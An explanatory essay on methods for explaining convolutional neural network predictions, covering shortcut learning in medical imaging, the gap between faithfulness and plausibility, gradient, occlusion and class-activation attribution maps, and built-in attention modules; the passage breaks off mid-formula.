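# Attribution maps, attention and joint training as ways to explain convolutional neural networks

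## What a convolutional network computes and what would count as explaining it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that takes in an image and outputs numbers, usually one score for each category the image might belong to. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the millions of numbers inside the network, adjusting them until the scores fit the labels on many example images. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, and a newer design, the transformer, has since taken over (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025, *Image Classification with CNNs*, Stanford University lecture). Researchers in medical imaging still train CNNs routinely.

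A trained CNN outputs a prediction without an explanation. It may assign a 97% probability that a brain scan shows a glioma, but a radiologist cannot tell from that number whether the prediction came from the tumour or from something else in the image. Researchers have several methods for explaining such predictions, but they disagree about which to trust.

### From pixels to a probability

A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high enters the network as a block of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The network's first layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, for example 5 by 5 by 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products plus a constant. The result is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then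 moves the filter over by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter five pixels wide fits into 28 positions along a side of 32, so the results form a 28-by-28 grid called a feature map. In the lecture's example, six filters produce six feature maps.

The filter uses the same weights at every position in the image. If it responds to vertical edges, it responds to them anywhere, and a high value in the top left of the feature map means there is a vertical edge in the top left of the image. Explanations drawn as maps over the image depend on this correspondence between positions in the feature map and positions in the image.

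After the convolution, the network applies ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. Without some step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big linear formula. The next layer takes the six feature maps as its input and runs new filters over them, and later layers do the same. Li and colleagues note that filters in the first layer often respond to edges and colour contrasts, while those in deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Between convolutions, pooling layers shrink the maps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes max pooling as the most common type. It keeps only the largest value in each small window, so 2-by-2 windows reduce a 24-by-24 map to 12 by 12. Shrinking the maps loses precision about location. In ResNet-50, a widely used CNN that recurs in the experiments on explanation, the last feature maps are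 32 times coarser than the image in each direction, so any explanation that starts from them is correspondingly blurry.

At the end sits a linear layer. It takes the condensed numbers from the last feature maps, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, once per category. The sum for a category is its logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a last formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

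pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of category i and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose a classifier for three kinds of brain tumour gives logits of 2 for glioma, 1 for meningioma and 0 for pituitary tumour. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter here: add 5 to all three and the probabilities stay the same. It follows that the probability of glioma can rise because the network found evidence against meningioma, while the glioma logit has not moved. An explanation of the logit and an explanation of the probability can therefore differ, even for the same image.

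During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. If the scan above really shows a glioma, the loss is 0.41, and if it shows a pituitary tumour, it is 2.41. The training algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight in the network went up by a tiny amount. This calculation is called backpropagation because it works backwards from the loss through the layers. The algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps on many batches of images.

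With the weights frozen, the same arithmetic can compute the gradient of one logit, such as the glioma score, with respect to the pixels. This gradient measures how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Many explanation methods start with a gradient of this kind, including Grad-CAM, which takes it with respect to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Because a gradient describes tiny changes, it may not predict what would happen to the score if the whole tumour were absent.

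### On what did this output depend?

In the survey *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) use "explanation" broadly, for any information that helps a user understand a model's decisions and communicate the reasons to others. The dispute over CNNs is about the narrower question of what a particular output depended on, such as whether it would have been different if a region of the image had been different.

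An explanation of how one trained network works may not carry over to the task itself. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) illustrates this with satellite images of farmland, where neighbouring colour bands carry much the same information. A network may rely heavily on one band even though others contain the same signal. A ranking of the bands then describes the solution this network happened to find, but does not establish which bands are needed to recognise the crop.

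People want to know what an output depended on mainly because networks often depend on the wrong thing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognised cows well on grass but not elsewhere, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that because pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. A shortcut is a feature, such as the grass or the token, that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

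Ordinary testing does not catch shortcuts, because engineers usually split one collection of images at random into a training part and a test part. A link between grass and cows in one part is therefore also present in the other. The resulting errors appear under distribution shift, when the network is applied to data that differ from its training data.

Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a case in *SpurBreast*. They arranged breast MRI slices so that, in both the training and the validation data, slices with a tumour came from 1.5 tesla scanners and slices without a tumour came from 3 tesla scanners. A ResNet-50 reached 99% accuracy on the validation images but only 52%, close to chance, on images from 150 other patients in which field strength was not linked to tumours. The same network trained on randomly chosen patients scored between 77% and 82%. The researchers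 repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and saw the same drop. The drop was smaller when they tied the label to the patient's ethnicity instead, with 72% accuracy on the unbiased images.

In the field-strength case, the shortcut is hard to find by looking at a map of the image. The two kinds of scan look alike to the eye, and they differ across the entire picture, so there is no particular spot for a map to mark. Even a map that correctly highlighted the tumour region might not show whether the network had used the tumour or the scanner's signature there.

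### A convincing map of the wrong reason

The case is simpler when a shortcut is local, meaning that it occupies a small part of the image. In a hypothetical hospital, one scanner stamps a small mark in the corner of every image it takes, and doctors send most patients with a suspected tumour to that scanner. A network trained on the hospital's images learns to rely on the mark. An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or a heatmap, is an image-sized map that scores how much each region contributed to one output of the network. In this example, the map gives its highest scores to the tumour rather than the mark.

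The radiologist finds this map convincing, so it has plausibility, meaning that it looks right to a person. It also does well on localisation, since the bright area overlaps the outline that experts drew around the tumour. But painting over the tumour leaves the network's answer unchanged, while erasing the mark flips it. The map therefore lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what the network's output depends on. A map that lit up only the mark would look wrong to the radiologist and score zero on localisation, but it would be faithful. It would also be more useful, because it would show the hospital, before it bought a new scanner, that the network relies on the mark.

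In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility for language models, and their argument carries over to images. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Comparing an explanation with expert labels cannot establish faithfulness either, because a tumour outline records where the tumour is in the patient, not how the network reached its output.

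Helping users make better decisions doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could infer from a sensible-looking highlight that the answer was correct, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

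In real networks too, localisation can improve without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and then trained it again with an extra loss term that rewards consistent maps. They report in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that the brightest point of the map fell on the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. Of their three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

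Without the extra term, the network was 95% accurate on pituitary tumours, but the brightest point of the map lay on the tumour in only 7% of those images. Either the network relied on something other than the tumour, or the map failed to show what it relied on, and no localisation score can distinguish the two. The first explanation is plausible for this dataset because Wallis and Buvat, in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (2022), classified its images with high accuracy after removing all information about the tumour itself. They suspect that the radiologists' choice of slices carries information about the diagnosis.

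Other public collections have cruder problems. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examines one in which the tumour-free images come from a different source than the rest. File metadata alone, with no anatomical information, separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.959. A CNN's input doesn't include file headers, but it does include overall brightness. Adding brightness statistics to the metadata raised accuracy on the four-way diagnosis from 0.652 to 0.830, compared with 0.25 for guessing. On data like these, a high score is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise tumours.

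### One network with several outputs

Engineers can also train a single network to make several predictions from the same input. This is called multi-task learning, and one way of getting explanations depends on it. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) describes the most common arrangement, in which all tasks use the same early and middle layers, called the shared encoder, and each task also has a few output layers of its own, called a head. A tumour classifier might have one head for the diagnosis and another that outlines the lesion. Outlining the lesion is then an auxiliary task, a second prediction that the network learns alongside the main one.

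Training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The number λ sets how much the second task counts. Each head receives a gradient only from its own loss, but the encoder receives the sum of both, so each update to its weights is a compromise between the two tasks. Ruder argues that this can help, in part because different tasks have different noise, some of which averages out, and because a feature that is hard to learn from one task may be easy to learn from the other. Joint training can also hurt if the tasks have little in common, because the second task pulls the encoder away from features that are useful for the first. Researchers call this negative transfer.

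*Can Multitask Learning Enhance Model Explainability?* (Najjar, Alshbib and Dengel, 2025) reports both outcomes on satellite data, with the main task given, for example, 60% or 80% of the total weight. A network that predicted crop type as well as yield explained 82% of the variation in yield, against 81% for one that predicted yield alone. Oddly, giving the network the crop type as an input lowered this to 77%. On a different dataset, where the main task was to identify the genus of trees, adding a second task left the score at 74.3 or lowered it to as little as 70.3, depending on the second task.

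A second output meant to explain the first may not do so, even if both come from the same encoder. The diagnosis head and the outline head take the same feature maps as input, but each has its own weights. The diagnosis head could put nearly all of its weight on a feature map that responds to the scanner mark, while the outline head could give that map no weight and still produce a perfect outline of the tumour.

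### Three camps

The field guide by Ras and colleagues puts the three competing approaches to explaining CNNs in separate categories. Post-hoc methods compute attribution maps after training has finished. They do not change the network, so they cannot make it less accurate. Attention maps come from a module in some networks that multiplies the internal features at each location by a weight. Displayed as an image, these weights show which locations the network amplified and which it damped. Supporters of attention maps value the fact that the weights take part in the computation. Joint training trains one network on the main task and an explanation objective at the same time, either by adding a head that produces the explanation or by adding a loss that penalises maps or stated reasons that differ from a target. Its supporters hope to improve both accuracy and explanation.

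Ras and colleagues class attention and joint training as "intrinsic" methods because the explanation is part of the model or of its output. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against inferring from this that the explanation must be faithful. In their view, researchers should check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods.

The camps disagree first about what those tests should be. Nobody can observe a network's reasons directly, so researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the regions that a map ranks highest and watching the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation simpler than the model can be faithful in every case, and prefer to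 ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. The camps also disagree on whether attribution maps and attention maps are faithful enough to rely on, whether joint training makes a network's explanations more faithful or only better-looking, and whether an encoder trained to support explanation as well as diagnosis becomes better or worse at diagnosis.

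## The case for explaining the network after training

Post-hoc methods compute attribution maps in two main ways. Some use gradients to calculate how the output would respond to small changes. Others alter the image and run the network again. Much of the case for post-hoc explanation is that none of these methods needs anything from the people who trained the network except the network itself.

### Gradients at the pixels

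The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from an imaginary classifier that is purely linear, so that the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights of such a classifier would already show how much each pixel matters. A CNN is not linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear formula approximates its score S:

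S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

One backward pass through the network gives w. Each colour pixel has three entries in w, and the map uses the largest absolute value among them.

Simonyan and colleagues also turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered them in the 2013 localisation contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. None of their five guesses had the correct box for 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without object locations.

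Input gradients tend to look speckled, and researchers often blur them before use. A deeper problem is that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit, even though only x could have raised the output. A classifier that is nearly certain may behave the same way.

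Their remedy is integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline image x′, usually a black one, and fades it step by step into the real image x. The method computes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the distance that the pixel value has moved:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, for networks built from the usual components, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives a meaning to the size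 and sign of each attribution. If F is a probability, an attribution of 0.03 stands for three percentage points.

Completeness also lets the user check the arithmetic. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and if the attributions do not add up to roughly the right total, the sum needs more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline that gets a score near zero and contains no signal of its own. A black image usually qualifies, but the formula then gives zero attribution to every black pixel in the real image. If a network relied on a dark patch in an X-ray, the map could not mark the fully black pixels in that patch.

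When applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the method gave high scores to a few small spots that appeared to be lesions. Attributions were positive on the rims of the spots and negative inside them. Sundararajan and colleagues infer from this that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. An eye specialist's outline of the same lesions would not have shown this reliance.

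### An argument from axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from a list of properties, or axioms, that any attribution method should satisfy, because they could not find an experiment they trusted. If erasing the pixels that a map ranks highest makes the network's score collapse, the map may be right, or the erased image may look so unlike the training data that the network's output means little. If the score barely changes, the fault may lie with the map or with the network. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that separated these possibilities, but they argue that axioms can at least rule out faults in the attribution method.

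Their sensitivity axiom requires that if an image and the baseline differ in one input and produce different outputs, that input gets a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom, as the formula above showed. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. Training could end with either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and a difference between their explanations would then correspond to no difference in behaviour. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass the score back through the layers by rules of their own, violate implementation invariance.

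Integrated gradients satisfies both implementation invariance and completeness, but so do other methods. To narrow the choice, Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from economics that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for dividing the cost of a joint project. The theorem adds two requirements. An input that the network does not depend on must get zero attribution, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input always meet all four conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

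The uniqueness result for integrated gradients is an unusually strong justification for an explanation method, but it covers only single paths. If averages over several paths are allowed, the Shapley–Shubik method from game theory satisfies the same axioms and can give different answers. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

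*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms now lead to integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for it, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds that one could reasonably consider methods that depend on how a network carries out its calculation. Someone who wants to know what happens inside the network, not only how its output varies with its input, might even prefer them. The axioms also do not determine the baseline.

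### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion, which needs no calculus, to test whether a network was using the object in an image or only its surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball".

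In another of their photographs, of a car, the feature map with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer reacted to the lettering, but the output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network may therefore be a poor guide to what the output depends on.

Each value in an occlusion map records an actual output of the network for an actual input, but the altered images are hard to choose. The size of the square and its fill both affect the map. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn that a classifier may label an oval patch of a photograph on a plain grey background "balloon". *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) introduces a component that can be added to any trained CNN without further training and removes the need to choose a fill colour.

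Covering one square at a time can also miss things. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either of them may leave the score for "dog" unchanged because the other is enough. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides random combinations of regions instead. It works as follows:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and crop it at a random offset. This gives a mask with soft edges.
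3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network, and note the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks and average them, giving each mask a weight equal to the probability it produced.

As a formula, with N masks Mₙ and a network f, the importance of pixel λ in image I is

S(λ) ≈ Σₙ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) · Mₙ(λ) / (N · E[M])

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average value of a mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a plainer reading: apart from the soft edges, S(λ) is the network's average output over the masks that leave pixel λ visible. A pixel that makes no difference therefore gets the average over all masks and not zero, so only the contrasts within a RISE map carry information.

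Petsiuk and colleagues use RISE to explain why a ResNet-50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. Because RISE uses only a network's inputs and outputs, it also works on networks whose internals are inaccessible. But it takes a lot of computing time. Petsiuk and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 8,000 times, once per mask, to explain one prediction, and some of their maps were still noisy.

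### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Gradients and occlusion both produce maps of the input. Another family of methods starts near the output, at the last feature maps.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one common design makes this easy. In some networks, the last convolutional layer leads into global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells, and a single linear layer turns those averages into logits. If Aₖ is feature map number k, Z the number of cells in it and wₖ its weight for the class, then, leaving out the constant,

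logit = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j) = Σᵢⱼ (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j)

The two sides add the same numbers in different orders. On the right, each cell (i,j) has its own contribution, and the contributions sum to the logit. Zhou and colleagues call the map of these contributions a class activation map, or CAM.

Networks with a different ending must be modified first. Zhou and colleagues replaced the final layers of several networks with average pooling and retrained them. They report a typical loss of one or two percentage points of accuracy, but the loss was larger for AlexNet, an early CNN. Its error on ImageNet rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two convolutional layers.

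Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by getting the weights from gradients. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the logit y with respect to every cell of every feature map. It then averages the gradients within each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

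Software then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it over the image.

To illustrate each step, suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 4 in the top-left cell, the second has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, and all other cells are 0. The head applies average pooling and then linear weights of 2 and −4.

| Step | First feature map | Second feature map |
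|---|---|---|
| Non-zero cell | 4, top left | 2, bottom right |
| Average of the four cells | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear weight | 2 | −4 |
| Contribution to the logit | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient at each cell (weight ÷ 4) | 0.5 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM weight αₖ | 0.5 | −1 |
| αₖ × non-zero cell | 2, top left | −2, bottom right |

The weighted sum is 2 in the top-left cell, −2 in the bottom-right cell and 0 elsewhere. Its cells add up to 0, which is the logit. So far the map fully explains how the head computed its score, because it shows that evidence in one corner cancelled out evidence in the other.

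Then the ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, and the finished map shows a single bright cell at the top left. If the second feature map had been empty, the logit would have been 2, but the finished map would have looked the same. The map therefore doesn't show whether the network rated the class as likely or whether equally strong evidence against the class offset the evidence for it.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the evidence for a class. It also made the maps better at locating objects. Without it, the share of ImageNet images on which their box was wrong rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. We can infer little about faithfulness from this gain in localisation. They also suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to compute a second map, which shows the evidence against the class that the ReLU removes. In the example, this second map has a 2 at the bottom right.

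The ReLU and the rescaling may also explain a result that Selvaraju and colleagues present as evidence of Grad-CAM's robustness. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. A user would want to know that the probability had collapsed, and a map that hardly changes doesn't show this.

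### When the weighted sum is exact

The cells in the example add up to the logit because the head is linear and pools by averaging. Each cell of a feature map therefore has the same gradient, wₖ/Z, for every image. Averaging identical gradients loses no information, and multiplying them by the cell values recovers the terms of the original sum. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same maps for such networks once the software has rescaled them. ResNets, including ResNet-50, have this kind of head.

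Grad-CAM can go wrong in other networks for two reasons. The first is that a linear layer acting directly on the feature maps, without pooling, can have a different weight for every cell. For example, a 2×2 feature map might have a 4 at the top left and a 2 at the bottom right, and the layer might give those cells weights of 1 and −1 and the other two cells weights of 0. The logit is then 2, but the gradients equal the weights, so they average to 0 and Grad-CAM returns a blank map. Draelos and Carin propose HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. Here it gives 4 and −2, which add up to the logit.

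HiResCAM cannot fix the other problem, which arises when the head has several layers with ReLUs between them, as in the older network VGG-16. The logit is then no longer a weighted sum of the cells, and the gradient describes only how it responds to small changes in them. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their weights a "partial linearization" of the later layers. For example, if a head computed 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the average of a feature map, then at x = 2 the score would be 1 but the gradient would be 0, and both methods would return a blank map. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that is guaranteed, for every CNN and every layer, to produce class-specific maps showing only the locations the network used.

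They compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, using two networks that they had altered to end in a linear layer without pooling. HiResCAM is provably exact for such networks, so any difference between the maps is an error in Grad-CAM. Yet the less accurate Grad-CAM maps were more plausible. Online workers who were shown 250 pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most types of object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines.

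In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the weights Grad-CAM gets by averaging gradients predict the effect of small changes no better than a spatial pattern estimated from the gradients, and usually worse. This is likely to matter for medical images, because a small lesion may produce large gradients in only a few cells, and averaging dilutes them with the background.

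Even where the sum is exact, it is exact for cells of the last feature maps, not for pixels. Each cell can draw on a much larger part of the image than the square that represents it in the finished map. Average pooling also ignores position. If a copy of a ResNet shifted all its last feature maps one cell to the right just before pooling, with the edge cells wrapping round, it would produce the same logits for every image, but its Grad-CAM map would move. Grad-CAM, the most popular post-hoc method, therefore breaks the axiom of implementation invariance, which supporters of integrated gradients consider fundamental.

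### Why leave the network alone?

Supporters of post-hoc explanation point out first that it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy. In a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the original VGG-16 had an ImageNet error of 30.38%, while the version that Zhou and colleagues had rebuilt for CAM had an error of 33.40%. Grad-CAM explained the original, so its users kept the lower error.

Explaining the network after training also needs no annotations beyond those used to train the classifier. Training a network to highlight tumours may require radiologists to outline them in thousands of scans, whereas a gradient can be computed with one backward pass through the existing classifier.

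Many networks are already in use, and the people who run them often cannot train them again. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) makes this argument for programs that look for suspicious links in changing networks, and it also applies to CNNs. The paper also argues that training for detection and explanation together mixes competing goals, and that each can improve independently if they are kept separate. A hospital could, for instance, switch from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM without changing its classifier. Both methods need gradients, however, and some file formats for deployed networks do not support them, as Pham (2023) notes in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*. Occlusion and RISE still work in those cases.

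The most important argument is that a post-hoc method examines the network as it is. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, Draelos and Carin write, the explanation should highlight the tracks. Selvaraju and colleagues give a real example, a VGG-16 they trained to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on images from the same source but scored only 82% on the test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the search results 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, and the new network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

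The improvement fits the diagnosis but does not prove that the maps were faithful, since balanced data might have helped even if they were not. Anyone could also have found the imbalance by counting, though the maps gave the researchers a reason to do so.

Selvaraju and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. In one study, 54 online workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly, and on average they rated VGG-16 as more reliable. The maps came from a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM, which later turned out to produce convincing maps even for networks with random weights. Selvaraju and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for the other methods they tried, but low for two methods that are supposed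 to measure the same thing.

Critics object to post-hoc explanation in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) observes that a post-hoc explanation comes from the explanation method, not the model, so it may not reflect the model's reasoning. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the stronger objection that such explanations are mere rationalisations and match the model's reasoning only by chance.

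"By chance" seems too strong for some of these methods. An occlusion map consists of the network's own outputs, and for a ResNet the Grad-CAM sum, before the ReLU, writes out the calculation of the logit cell by cell. The objection is stronger against Grad-CAM on a network with a deep head, where nothing guarantees that the bright cells contributed to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues also accept that their attributions show how much each input counted, but not how the inputs interacted or what logic the network applied to them.

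## The case for reading attention maps

Attention maps seem to avoid the objection that a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, because they show weights that the network itself multiplied its features by.

However, researchers use the word "attention" for two different things, and the argument applies only to the first. Built-in attention is a weighting module inside the network, trained together with the classifier. A fitted mask comes from a separate module, which is trained to highlight parts of the image after the classifier is finished and its weights are frozen. The resulting maps look alike, but the fitted mask has no effect on the frozen classifier's predictions.

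### Weights without a location

Some built-in attention has nothing to do with location. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, introduced a block that gives one weight to each whole feature map, or channel. If Aₖ is feature map number k, the block computes

zₖ = average of all cells of Aₖ

s = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁ z))

new Aₖ = sₖ × Aₖ

The first line is the "squeeze", which reduces each feature map to its average. The second is the "excitation", in which two small layers with learned weights W₁ and W₂ turn these averages into channel weights. The sigmoid function σ keeps each channel weight between 0 and 1.

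*Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) states that the block copies each channel weight unchanged to every location. If the weight is 0.9, the network multiplies every value in that feature map by 0.9. Because the weight is the same everywhere, it doesn't show which parts of the image the network relies on.

The weights are also hard to use as a guide to which features matter. Hu and colleagues compared the weights for images of four classes, including goldfish and planes. Early blocks gave all four classes similar weights, while the weights in later blocks differed more by class. But in a block near the end of the network, most weights were close to 1, so the block changed its input very little. Removing all the blocks from the last stage raised the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring) by less than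 0.1 percentage points.

Engineers adopted the block because it made networks more accurate. It reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 24.80% to 23.29% for 0.26% more computation, and networks built from it won the 2017 ImageNet contest. Part of the improvement probably came from the extra weights alone. In a longer training run, the error was 23.30% for the plain network, 22.93% for a version with as many added weights but no squeeze, and 22.28% with the full block.

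### CBAM adds a weight for each location

The Convolutional Block Attention Module, or CBAM, weights channels first and then locations. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, summarise it in two formulas:

F′ = M_c(F) ⊗ F

F″ = M_s(F′) ⊗ F′

Here F is the stack of feature maps that enters the module, M_c holds one weight per channel, and M_s holds one weight per location. The symbol ⊗ means element-wise multiplication, with each channel weight copied to all locations and each location weight copied to all channels.

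The module computes M_c by taking the average and the maximum of each feature map, passing both lists through the same two small layers, adding the results and applying a sigmoid. It computes M_s by taking the average and the maximum across channels at each location, then combining the two resulting grids into a single map with a 7-by-7 filter and a sigmoid.

The two feature maps from the Grad-CAM example can show how this affects a prediction. One had a 4 at the top left, the other had a 2 at the bottom right, and all other cells were 0. Their averages are 1 and 0.5, and their maxima are 4 and 2. Suppose the trained layers turn these into channel weights of 0.9 and 0.5, so that the 4 becomes 3.6 and the 2 becomes 1. Across channels, the average and maximum are then 1.8 and 3.6 at the top left, and 0.5 and 1 at the bottom right. Suppose the filter and sigmoid turn these into location weights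 of 0.8 at the top left, 0.5 at the bottom right and 0.3 in the two empty corners. Multiplying by these weights gives final values of 2.88 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right.

In the earlier example, average pooling and linear weights of 2 and −4 produced a logit of 0. With the new values, the same head gives 2 × 0.72 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.94. The attention weights changed the output, which a map computed afterwards cannot do. But the location map doesn't show that the evidence at the bottom right counted against the class, because the map has no sign and is the same for all classes.

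Real networks make the map harder to read. A ResNet-50 with CBAM has a module in each of its 16 blocks, so it produces 16 location maps. Each block also has a skip connection, which adds the block's input to the module's output. A low weight therefore reduces what the block adds at a location, but not the features already there. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) also points out that a convolution produces the location map, so each weight may depend on too small a neighbourhood.

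Woo and colleagues reported that CBAM cut ResNet-50's ImageNet error from 24.56% to 22.66%. The channel weights, which can't be drawn over the image, brought it down to 22.80% on their own, so the location map accounts for only 0.14 of the 1.90 percentage points gained. Researchers still add CBAM to CNNs. *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025), for example, applies it to astronomical images.

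### Classifying from a weighted average alone

Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, designed a stricter form of built-in attention, in which features cannot go around the map. The final layers of a CNN normally receive a global vector g that summarises the whole image. Jetley and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average of local vectors. The local vector ℓᵢ contains the values of all the feature maps at location i. Each location gets a compatibility score, for which they tried two formulas:

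cᵢ = u · (ℓᵢ + g), with a learned vector u, or cᵢ = ℓᵢ · g

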